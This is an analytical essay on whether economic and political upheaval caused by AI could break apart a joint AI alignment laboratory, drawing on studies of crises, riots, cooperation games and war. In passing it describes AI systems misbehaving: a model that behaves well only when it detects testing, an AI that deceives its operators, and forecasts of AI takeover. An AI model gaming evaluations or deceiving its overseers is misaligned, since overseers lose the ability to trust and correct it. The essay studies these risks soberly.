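Financial crises have had larger and faster political effects than robots. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections and more than 100 crises in 20 democracies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third on average, which would take a party from 6 percent to 8 percent. Governments lost seats, and parliaments split into more parties.

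Funke and colleagues also found that violent riots doubled, anti-government demonstrations almost tripled and general strikes increased by at least a third in the five years after a crisis, compared with the five years before. Most of the political effects had faded after ten years, although the number of parties in parliament stayed higher.

Ordinary recessions and severe slumps without a financial crash had much weaker effects. Funke and colleagues suggest that people may see a financial crisis as an inexcusable failure by bankers and politicians, and resent paying for bailouts. They may be more forgiving when a war or an oil shock causes the damage. If blame explains the stronger effects of financial crises, the reaction to AI could be strong too, because a small number of well-known companies are building it deliberately and some have warned that it could take people's jobs. But this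 goes well beyond the data, which include no economic crisis caused by AI.

AI could also cause a financial crisis without replacing any workers. If investors decided that AI companies were worth far less than they had thought, the losses might spread to banks and pension funds. The political effects could resemble those of earlier crises, especially if governments rescued the banks. But a crash might also slow AI development.

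### What these studies can predict about AI

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that people who lose work or status to AI will protest more or vote for parties outside the mainstream, particularly if they have few other jobs to go to. The studies are much less useful for predicting how large the reaction will be.

The studies of machines compare people or places within a country. If AI eliminated the same share of jobs in every American county, a comparison between counties would find no effect, even if the whole country were in turmoil. The United States also had only 1.7 industrial robots for every thousand workers in 2015, and an AI that could do half of all office work would be far outside the range that Frey and colleagues studied. Scaling up their estimates would therefore be little better than guessing.

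AI may also affect different people than robots did. Robots mostly replaced factory workers without degrees, many of them men. AI that writes software and legal documents threatens the jobs of people with more education, who often have more savings and better political connections. They might support different parties than the factory workers did, or get government help sooner.

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can substitute for human thinking more generally than earlier technologies could, and that it will change the economy much faster. If he is right, we should expect more disruption than in the past, because many people who lose their jobs will have no other work to move into. A labourer who lost work to the threshing machine in 1830 could sometimes find a job in a factory town, but an accountant would gain little by retraining as a translator if AI could do both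 jobs.

On the other hand, AI could produce enough growth to pay for generous compensation. Amodei proposes insurance for people who have to accept lower wages, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. Colantone similarly argues that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so there is at least more money to redistribute.

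Governments might not share out the money. Frey and colleagues cite estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14 percent and people worked longer hours. In the United States in the mid-twentieth century, telephone operators and dock workers also lost their jobs to machines, but most workers could move into better-paid work, so resistance was much milder. Caprettini and Voth studied an extreme case, the Swing riots, and write that technological unemployment has rarely caused social unrest so far.

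### Worry, politics and disorder

Surveys are a poor guide to whether disorder is coming, because people can worry about a technology for years without doing much about it. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 72 percent of Americans feared a future where computers and robots do more human jobs, and 58 percent wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper than people. Three years later, Caprettini and Voth called unrest over new technology rare, so worry on this scale does not reliably lead to riots.

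Worry about AI seems to have become politically important, meaning that it affects how people vote or what governments do. In 2026, Anthropic published policy proposals for dealing with job losses and promised substantial money to support them. Amodei reports that many policymakers have become more willing to act, though he still describes lasting mass job loss as a "decent possibility" to prepare for, not as something that has already happened.

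Amodei also discusses public hostility to data centres. People often say they are concerned that the centres will raise energy prices, and Anthropic has promised to cover such increases. Amodei thinks the hostility largely reflects wider anxiety about AI and the economy. He may be right, but as the head of an AI company he is not a neutral judge of people's motives, and some may simply be worried about their electricity bills.

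Opposing a data centre at a planning meeting is ordinary politics. Setting fire to one would be disorder, but upheaval would mean something like attacks so frequent that the police could not contain them, or a government that fell because it could not cope with mass unemployment. A planning dispute might delay a joint laboratory's data centre by a year, while the fall of a government could remove one of the laboratory's members.

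Average unemployment figures can also miss the early signs. In parts of England where threshing machines had spread, winter unemployment was 7.6 percent, compared with 5.5 percent elsewhere, but summer unemployment was no higher. An annual average for the whole country would have shown very little of this. Similarly, a low national unemployment rate could hide severe job losses in one profession or among people looking for their first job. Amodei wants governments to track job losses from AI much more closely, since they have data that companies lack.

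### Forecasts of rapid progress

Some forecasters now expect AI to advance much faster than politics reacted in any of the historical cases. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. The update defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

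Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues say this would put the effect of AI on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. However, the estimate covers only Anthropic, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

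The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time:

- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
- Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own estimate for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
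- In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines. The large change came less than three months after that.

Progress in 2025 was also slower than the original scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, and later raised that figure to about 75 percent. Anyone planning a five-year laboratory should allow for the forecast to move by several years again, in either direction.

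Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how other well-known figures reacted to the METR estimate. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical.

If the November forecast is roughly right, upheaval from job losses will probably come too late to be what stops the research. In the historical cases, politics took years to react:

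| Episode | What changed | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines in England | Machines became cheaper and more reliable after 1810 | More than 3,000 riots, beginning in 1830 | About 20 years |
| Industrial robots in the United States | Robot use rose between 2011 and 2015 | A larger swing to Trump in exposed counties in 2016 | One to five years |
| Financial crises in 20 democracies | Banking systems failed | More protests and weaker governments | Strongest within five years |

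AI might spread more quickly than threshing machines did, since a company can start using a new model without building or delivering anything. Upheaval would still take time, because employers first have to reorganise, dismissed workers have to use up their savings, and voters may have to wait for an election. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027 and takeoff then lasts about 18 months, as in Gan's model, the most dangerous systems could exist by early 2029. By then, a joint laboratory founded in 2027 would be less than halfway through its five years, and most of the people who would eventually lose their jobs to AI might still be working.

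Some kinds of upheaval could happen much faster. Share prices can collapse in a day. Amodei writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that leading models pose real cybersecurity risks that could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. He also worries that AI could help someone seize power suddenly. A government that believed a rival was months away from superintelligence might threaten war long before AI had affected jobs in its own country. The studies of threshing machines and robots provide no evidence about how likely these events are.

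Some invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the premise. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the November forecast is roughly right, in which case job losses have a 10 percent chance of causing upheaval in time to affect the research. If the forecast is wrong and takeoff comes a decade later, suppose that chance is 50 percent. The overall chance is then 26 percent (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5). If there is also a separate 20 percent chance of sudden upheaval, such as a crash or an international crisis, whenever takeoff comes, the chance of at least one kind rises to about 41 percent. Most of the danger comes from sudden upheaval if takeoff is soon and from job losses if it is later.

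A deliberate slowdown would change these odds. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. A five-year pause would give a joint laboratory time to finish its work. But unless the pause also covered the use of existing models, employers would have five more years to replace workers with them, which would make upheaval from job losses more likely while the laboratory was still running.

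## How could upheaval damage a joint research project?

The third premise is that upheaval, if it arrives in time, would make companies and governments less able or less willing to keep their promises to one another. Writers who defend this premise mostly offer causal chains and scenarios rather than measurements. None discusses anything quite like the imagined five-year, seven-member laboratory, but their arguments suggest several ways it could fail.

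### From a social media feed to a blocked budget

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in 2022 that existing AI could already weaken society's response to catastrophic dangers. One of their causal paths starts with recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, and ends in a legislature:

1. Social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they train recommender systems to keep people on the site for as long as possible.
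2. Posts that make people angry hold their attention, so the systems promote them. The systems also tend to show people posts that agree with what they already think.
3. The public becomes more polarised and believes more false claims, some of which foreign governments spread on purpose. During its 2016 campaigns, Russia's Internet Research Agency used Facebook's feed to gather like-minded users into large groups, then gradually made them more receptive to disinformation.
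4. Elected representatives become as partisan as their voters and refuse to compromise.
5. The legislature struggles to pass important laws, including laws about existential risks.

The laboratory's member governments would probably need legislators to approve money for the data centre each year. If a governing party had promised the money, the opposition might vote against it for that reason alone.

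The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this path. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite plenty of research on how feeds and disinformation work, but they only suggest that polarised voters may produce partisan legislators, and they don't estimate how many laws fail as a result. Polarisation also tends to build up over years, so it is more like a weakness than an upheaval. It leaves a country less able to cope when a banking crisis or a disputed election comes.

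Rivalry between countries could also damage a joint project. An AI arms race would divert governments' attention and money from other dangers, much as some writers feared that COVID-19 would distract the world from climate change and nuclear proliferation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think relations between states deserve particular study, because tension in those relations affects five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram. But they call conclusions of this kind "speculative at best". They also deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so the diagram can't show whether AI weakens society's response on balance.

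### Many problems at once

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, imagines that developers have aligned their AI well enough to give its owner a major strategic advantage, but do not know how to align superintelligence. At least three companies are within six months of each other in AI development. Several dangers become serious at about the same time: a war between countries, a terrorist attack using AI, a company or country seizing power, and an AI that nobody controls. Governments have no detailed plans, and nobody is sure whether the companies or the military are in charge.

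Any one of these dangers could occupy a head of government for months, and the leaders of a laboratory whose results are three years away would struggle to get a meeting. Blame would also be hard to assign, because in the scenario everyone has an excuse for racing, such as a rival country that was racing too or a military that would not allow a pause. If members can't tell who broke an agreement first, they won't know which one to punish.

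The scenario is weaker evidence for the third premise than it first appears. The companies in it race because being first is worth so much, and they would have the same reason to race in a calm world. Rapid AI progress causes both the upheaval and the refusal to cooperate, so removing the upheaval might not restore much cooperation. Hobbhahn also supposes that academics in the United States and China who worry about uncontrolled AI keep exchanging ideas throughout, so informal research cooperation survives even though any chance of an agreement to slow down disappears.

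One reader objected that such a slow takeoff would probably include a deadly accident, and that dozens of deaths in a single incident would change the politics. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life would look small next to the benefits of AI at the time. The reader pointed out that French voters have tended to see the harm from nuclear accidents as small next to the benefits of nuclear energy, while German and Italian voters have not. If the laboratory's member governments disagreed in the same way after an AI accident, one might want to double the laboratory's funding while another might see no need to.

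*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) reaches a similar view. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, is more optimistic and thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well. If it turns out badly, Barak's guess is a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single one is to blame. AI will probably bring radical economic, social and political changes within a short period, Barak argues, and many dangers can be destabilising without being catastrophic. Examples include safety incidents that frighten people, growing inequality, and wild swings between deploying AI everywhere and restricting it. Barak compares this to 1914, when no country intended to start a four-year world war.

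The essay sketches one way this could happen. It does not mention joint laboratories, but nearly every step could damage one:

| Step in Barak's scenario | Possible effect on the laboratory |
|---|---|
| People blame AI for job losses, and the building of data centres slows down | The laboratory's own data centre opens late |
| Computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers | The promised tenth of each company's computing power costs more to give up |
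| Terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government stops the general release of new models | Foreign staff lose access to the models they were studying |
| China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme | Chinese researchers can no longer take part |
| The two countries race as they did over the hydrogen bomb, until one is tempted to strike first | Governments treat the research as a military secret |

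The laboratory could survive a late data centre or more expensive chips, but it would have much more trouble if both happened and it then lost its foreign staff. However, the "hot mess" category is hard to test because almost any disaster with several causes would fit it. Barak accepts that such scenarios are inherently unpredictable.

### Disempowerment spirals

The steps in that scenario make each other worse. A disempowerment spiral, as described in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), is a more specific feedback loop in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang that bribes the police and frightens witnesses becomes harder to prosecute, which lets it bribe and frighten more people. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

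A spiral might begin when an AI system shuts down part of a country's banking network. The crisis brings down the country's government, and its successor withdraws from the laboratory. With less money and fewer staff, the researchers take longer to find out why such systems misbehave, so more incidents follow. Barak supports the last part of this spiral by arguing that better safety research would make a hot mess less volatile.

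Whether every member eventually leaves the laboratory depends on how strongly each departure encourages others. Suppose that each departure causes half of another on average, because the remaining members have to pay more. One departure then leads to about two in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), and five members remain. If each departure causes 0.9 of another, the total comes to ten, which is more members than the laboratory has, so everyone leaves. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but the members could lower it, for example by agreeing in advance that no one has to cover a missing partner's share.

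Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think people can often stop a spiral early, but that it eventually passes a critical threshold after which they can't stop it without outside help. The threshold usually comes well before the final collapse. A company may be beyond saving once too many of its best employees have left, even though it stays open for years. For the laboratory, the threshold might be the departure of the few people who understand how a long series of experiments fits together, since a later government could not quickly replace them even if it restored the budget.

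Acting early is therefore important. A reader of *Catastrophe through Chaos* argued for setting up emergency response teams before they are needed, and had nearly founded one. A promised grant never arrived, and other funders turned down the project, which would have cost $200,000 to $500,000, partly because they did not see the point of preparing for volatile periods.

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt admit that they don't have "a tight argument" that most existential risks involve such spirals. They reason that humanity has a fair amount of control over its surroundings today and nearly everyone would want to prevent a catastrophe, so people must lose control at some point before one happens. They find it easier to imagine this happening gradually than all at once. This is reasonable, but it gives little indication of how common spirals are compared with threats that people notice and contain.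 Many institutions respond more forcefully once a threat has hurt them.

### Reasoning, implementation and coordination

Spirals can damage three kinds of response capacity. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt define reasoning capacity as the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do, and implementation capacity as the ability to carry out that plan. Groups also need coordination capacity, which lets their members work together. Most of the threats they considered caused broad damage that left people less able to deal with other problems too. A failure of the telephone and internet networks, for example, would harm all three capacities.

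Suppose the laboratory's staff discover in their second year that a widely used model behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. In calm times, the member governments would read the report, ask outside experts to check it and pay for more tests. If a bank run started the same week, ministers might not read the report for months, and they might not believe it. Fabricated recordings have become very convincing, which, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, allows people to dismiss true and damaging evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend"). A company could claim that a genuine record of its model misbehaving was a forgery. Scientists have a partial defence, because a sceptical member can run the same test on the same model, so upheaval would probably damage ministers' judgement more than researchers'.

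The laboratory's implementation capacity depends on money, electricity and chips. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a military bombardment that destroys a country's chip factories. The laboratory could keep using its existing chips after such an attack, but its staff had planned to study larger models as the project went on. They might instead have to repeat tests on old models while companies that had stockpiled chips moved ahead. Budget cuts could have a similar effect. A government that had to rescue its banks might keep paying salaries, which are politically awkward to cut, and postpone the expensive experiments.

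Members can lose the ability to cooperate even if they all still have money. The government that signed the agreement may lose power to one that sees the laboratory as its opponents' project. Suppose that in calm conditions each of the three governments has a 5 percent chance each year of being replaced by one that would leave. The chance that all three stay for five years is then 46 percent (0.95¹⁵). If upheaval raises the yearly chance of replacement to 20 percent, the chance that all three stay falls to about 4 percent (0.8¹⁵). These figures assume that one government's replacement doesn't affect the others' chances, and that nothing binds successors to the agreement. If the governments paid all five years' money into a fund at the start, a successor that wanted to leave would have much less left to withdraw.

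Some kinds of cooperation can survive the loss of one capacity, such as trust. Countries that no longer trust each other can still do alignment research separately if they have the chips and staff. But they could hardly hold back their most capable systems together, because each would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

### Why members might cheat when the future looks uncertain

Upheaval could also undermine cooperation between members that still want the laboratory to succeed, because it makes them care less about their future dealings with each other. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) attribute much of the success or failure of cooperation between states to how far their interests overlap, how many states are involved, and how much they care about these future dealings, which they call the "shadow of the future".

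In a simplified project with just two members, each decides every year whether to deliver the chips and staff it promised or quietly hold some back. If both deliver, each gets a benefit of 3. If both hold back, each gets 1. If only one holds back, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, a member gains more by holding back whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

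The members can improve on this if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each promises to deliver until the other cheats, and never to deliver again after that. A member that cheats gains 2 this year, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If the member values next year's benefits at a fraction *w* of this year's, and the year after's at *w*², the later losses add up to 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ + … = 2*w*/(1 − *w*). This is less than 2 if *w* is below 0.5, and the threat then no longer deters cheating.

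The weight is a member's patience, or how much it values a benefit next year compared with one today, multiplied by the chance that its partner will still be there. If patience is 0.9 and the partner has a 0.9 chance of remaining, the weight is 0.81 and the weighted later losses total 8.5, more than the 2 gained by cheating. If upheaval cuts the partner's chance of remaining to 0.5, the weight falls to 0.45 and the weighted later losses total 1.6, so the member gains more by cheating than it loses.

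| Situation | Patience | Chance partner remains | Weight on next year | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Partner close to collapse | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| Partner less stable | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Leaders less patient | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Less stable and less patient | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | No |

The last three rows show how several moderate problems can together do damage that one alone could not. A government worried about surviving until next month becomes less patient, and the same crisis may make its partner less stable. This is a specific mechanism behind the warnings about many problems at once, although the numbers are invented.

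Agreements to wait are more fragile than joint research in this model, because breaking a pause can bring a bigger reward. If cheating is worth 9 instead of 5, the weight has to be at least 0.75, and even a moderately less stable partner would end the agreement. Upheaval could also help cooperation by making its failure more frightening. If the benefit when both members hold back falls from 1 to 0 in the original example, and being cheated becomes worse still, the required weight drops to 0.4, so cooperation would survive even with the partner close to collapse. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually respond to danger.

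Experiments do confirm that the chance of meeting again matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played games of this type for money. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play another. They used the data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round, with payoffs somewhat kinder to cooperation than those above:

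| Experience | 10.5% chance of another round | 89.5% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% cooperate | 62% cooperate |
| Seventh game | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 81% |

Experienced players responded strongly to the chance of another round, but beginners hardly did. Companies and governments have founded few, if any, joint alignment laboratories, so they may resemble beginners. If so, upheaval might reduce their cooperation by less than the theory predicts. But they employ lawyers and diplomats who spend their careers thinking about repeated dealings, which most participants in an experiment do not.

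Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that people often fail to cooperate even when the threat of retaliation should be enough to make them do so. Cooperation was high only when it made sense even for a player with considerable doubt about what the other would do. In the laboratory example, a member with a weight of 0.81 does better by delivering even if it thinks there is only a 13 percent chance that its partner will follow the same strategy instead of always holding back. At a weight of 0.6, that chance has to be 50 percent. Upheaval can therefore undermine cooperation well before the weight falls to 0.5, especially if it also gives members new reasons to doubt each other.

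If a joint laboratory is due to close after exactly five years, both members have a reason to cheat in the final year because they have no later cooperation to protect. If they expect this, they have nothing to protect in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. People in experiments don't fully follow this logic, but they often cooperate much less in the last round than in the first. Members could avoid a fixed end by making the agreement renewable. Companies and governments also deal with each other in trade, defence and other matters, so cheating at the laboratory could harm them elsewhere. A war or a collapse in trade would remove much of this deterrent too.

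### AI tools that could help

AI could also strengthen the capacities that upheaval damages. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Cotton-Barratt wrote with Lizka Vaintrob, proposes developing certain tools sooner than the market would. Forecasting systems with a good record could warn leaders of trouble and give rival governments a shared view of what to expect. Other tools could help those governments negotiate agreements and check that everyone was keeping them. To help carry out plans, the paper suggests automating alignment research, as Resolution is trying to do.

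Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how some of these tools might work, including automated negotiation. Each party would tell its own AI delegate what it wants. The delegates would then share private information with a neutral system, which would search for a deal that every party would accept and propose it without revealing who said what. Parties would still sometimes gain by lying to this system, and mathematical results show that no design can remove that incentive entirely without giving up many good deals.

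Confidential monitoring would deal more directly with cheating. Suppose a company says it has given the laboratory a tenth of its computing power but won't show its rivals its records. The company and the other members could agree on an AI auditor and the questions it should answer. The auditor would examine all the records, request anything that seemed missing, and report its answers along with any sign that the company had tried to mislead it. The company's data would then be deleted from the auditor's servers.

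Faster detection makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated game. The calculation above assumed that members discover cheating after a year. If they need two years, the weight on next year has to be at least 0.71, because the cheat keeps the gains for longer. If an auditor lets them discover and punish cheating within six months, a weight of 0.25 is enough. Cooperation would then be worthwhile even with the partner close to collapse.

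But an auditor cannot keep that partner in the project. Even an honest member with a 50 percent chance of remaining each year has only a 6 percent chance of lasting from the first year to the fifth. The tools are also unfinished. Forethought thinks that the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation does not yet exist, and that confidential monitoring needs extremely reliable systems. It expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses, and warns that the same tools could help companies collude against the public or a small group plan a coup.

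Lizka Vaintrob argues that people planning for advanced AI too often assume it will arrive in a world that earlier AI has barely changed. AI auditors and forecasting systems may be far better than today's by the time the laboratory needs them. But if the upheaval began with an AI system that deceived its operators, governments might be unwilling to let another AI system judge whether their rivals were telling the truth. Members would be more likely to trust an auditor if they had already used it on minor matters for several calm years.

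## Do people and states cooperate more when they are threatened?

The fourth premise, that nothing offsets the loss of partners, would be false if danger led as many partners to join as disorder caused to leave. Researchers have studied how people respond to danger by staging conflicts, running games for money and visiting villages that have lived through war. People in danger often cooperate more, but mostly with members of their own group.

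Whether people and states cooperate more when they are threatened depends largely on where the danger comes from. A shared threat, such as a drought in two neighbouring countries, harms all parties and comes from none of them. A rival threat is one that one party poses to another, such as a country massing its army on another's border.

### Two groups of boys at a summer camp

In 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran a three-week camp for 11-year-old boys at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys did not know that the camp staff were researchers. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) explains that the researchers chose healthy, well-adjusted boys from similar families who had never met, so that nobody could blame the results on old quarrels. They kept two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, apart until each had its own leaders and customs,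 then set them against each other in a tournament that only one could win. The groups soon began raiding each other's cabins, and the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag.

The staff first brought the groups together for meals and a film, but the boys used these occasions to insult each other. Then the staff staged problems that neither group could solve alone. The drinking water failed, the truck that carried the food would not start, and the camp could not afford a film unless both groups helped to pay. The groups worked together each time, but their hostility returned after the first joint tasks and faded only after several. Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave* describes how the boys shared tools to find the fault in the water supply and then fell out again over a meal.

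Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that during the conflict, the boys in one group chose almost no friends from the rival group. Afterwards, 23 percent of their choices were from the rival group, and the second group's share was 36 percent. The share of the harshest judgments, such as "all of them are stinkers", fell from 21 to 1.5 percent in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other.

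The water failure was a small shared threat. At an earlier camp, in 1949, Sherif had tried to unite two hostile groups against a common enemy in a softball game against an outside team. Bazar writes that the peace was only temporary and that the match created a new conflict with the outsiders. Sherif did not use the method again because he thought uniting some groups against others would lead to larger conflicts in the long run.

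Later critics have questioned how the researchers ran the camps. Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, found that staff manipulated the scores to increase rivalry and let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the losers might want to go home. At a camp in 1953, some staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Sherif ended that camp early after the boys worked out that it was an experiment. Only one of the three camps ended in reconciliation, and his later summaries focused on that one.

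The criticism most damages the idea that ordinary boys become enemies as soon as they compete. It also weakens the evidence that joint tasks ended the conflict, because the staff who had been stoking it now wanted it to end, and no comparison group went without the tasks. The boys did keep fighting through the meals and film after the tournament was over, which is some evidence that the staff's change of aim wasn't enough by itself. But the staff had created the problems and knew the boys could solve them, whereas nobody can promise that alignment can be solved.

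### People who have lived through war

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) combined data from 16 studies of people in countries including Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi, Nepal and Georgia. The studies compared people who had experienced more wartime violence with similar people who had experienced less, usually several years after the fighting.

In games played for money, people who had experienced more violence were more generous to members of their own village or group by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a generosity ranking to about the 60th percentile. Towards outsiders the difference was only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and only four estimates covered outsiders. War did not make people more hostile to outsiders in these games.

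Three of the studies took place in Sierra Leone after its civil war of 1991 to 2002. In a survey of more than 10,000 households, 44 percent of respondents said a member of their household had died in the conflict. People from households that had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings. A second team asked 586 adults to divide rewards between themselves and a stranger. Eight years after the violence, victims were 23 percentage points less likely to choose selfishly when the stranger came from their own village, but no less likely when the stranger came from a distant one. In the third study, young street footballers who had seen more violence shared more with teammates, but not with opponents, and received more yellow and red cards.

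Tajikistan was an exception. Neighbours had often fought each other in its civil war, and more than a decade later people who had experienced violence were less trusting of an anonymous person from their own village, who might have been on the other side. An attack from outside might therefore unite a country, while a civil war could leave its ministries unable to work together.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to suffer violence, so cooperative people may have been more likely to become victims, or the least cooperative may have moved away. Bauer and colleagues are somewhat reassured that studies using different methods reached similar results. The comparisons also cannot show whether a whole country becomes more cooperative, because no identical country avoided the war.

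Nearly all of these studies also measured behaviour after the danger had passed, while a joint laboratory would need its members to cooperate during it. One small study did follow 50 older Israelis before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. They temporarily became more willing to reward cooperation and punish people who did not cooperate. In a survey of almost 40,000 people in 35 countries, those with a family history of war tended to be more active in community groups but to trust central government less, which is less encouraging for a project that depends on governments.

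### Rivals, bad luck and exaggerated threats

A laboratory game can separate the effect of a rival from the effect of danger itself. In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, Barclay and Benard (2020) put 120 people in Canada into 40 groups of three. Each group played 20 rounds as co-owners of a business that might fail. In each round, every player received 50 or 80 "lab dollars" and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by half and the three players shared it equally, so players got back only 50 cents of each dollar they contributed. But each dollar contributed lowered the chance of failure by half a percentage point. If the business failed, all three players lost their earnings from that round and the one before.

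Barclay and Benard told half of the groups that rival businesses might outcompete them, and the other half that their business might run out of money in an uncertain economy. Fewer than 6 percent of the words in the instructions differed, and the odds and payments were identical. Players who had read about rivals contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money.

Both kinds of group gave more as the danger grew, with contributions rising by about 2.4 percentage points when the apparent chance of failure rose by 10 percentage points. The advantage of having a rival seemed to disappear at the highest levels of danger, although the statistical evidence is borderline. If the effect is real, people who are nearly certain to lose everything stop caring where the threat comes from, and a frightening enough shared threat could motivate them as much as an enemy would.

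However, the game measured cooperation only within each business. Players could not cooperate with rival businesses, because the rivals did not exist. The result suggests that an American company would cooperate more with its own government if it feared China, but it provides no evidence that American and Chinese developers would cooperate with each other.

Players could also pay to change the threat level that the others in their group saw, and on average they exaggerated it. The player with the larger income spent about 1.50 lab dollars a round on manipulation, enough to raise the apparent danger by 7.5 percentage points and bring in 1.80 lab dollars of extra contributions from the other two. When the threat was a rival, high earners exaggerated more than low earners. In three earlier studies, Barclay and Benard (*Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, 2013) found that less cooperative players also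 manipulated the others more.

This should make governments cautious about warnings from people who would benefit from the response. The head of an AI company who says a foreign rival is catching up may be right, but may also gain subsidies or lighter regulation if officials believe it. Governments that have heard several exaggerated warnings may ignore an accurate one.

### Paying to avoid a disaster

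In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game in which a group has to pay to prevent a disaster. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, a player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, they probably lose all of that money. Each player's fair share is €20, half of their money.

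Milinski and colleagues tried three levels of risk, with ten groups at each:

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Each player keeps if all give half | Each player keeps on average if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Not paying made financial sense for the groups facing a 10 percent risk, because saving the fund would have cost them more than the disaster did on average. At 90 percent, paying left each player five times better off than doing nothing, yet half of the groups still failed. Greater danger clearly helped, but it did not make cooperation reliable, even when everyone knew the odds.

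Members of a joint alignment laboratory would disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe. A government that put it at 10 percent might behave like the players in the bottom row, while another that put it at 90 percent urged the first to contribute. Upheaval would help only if it convinced the first government that the risk was higher.

Later experiments have made the game more realistic by giving players unequal amounts of money. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90 percent version but gave the six players between €20 and €60 each, keeping the total the same. Poorer players bore an unfair share of the effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also found that poorer players contributed disproportionately. A laboratory could face a similar problem if its richest members, who have the most computer chips, waited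 for the others to pay.

Fear can persuade people to contribute more, but upheaval could also destroy some of their money partway through. In the 90 percent version, suppose that two of the six players lose everything before they have contributed. The other four can still reach €120 by giving €30 each, which leaves each of them €10, more than the €4 they could expect if nobody gave anything. If a third player loses everything, the remaining three have to give all of their €40 each. They would keep nothing, so in money terms they would do better to give nothing and accept the 90 percent risk of losing their money.

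Talking seems to help people cooperate when they face a shared risk. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen, even if they came from different cultures. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became more willing to continue when the group had fallen behind. Members of a laboratory would therefore benefit from being able to keep talking during a crisis, although this would do little to change a member that had already decided to cheat.

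### When nobody knows where the danger begins

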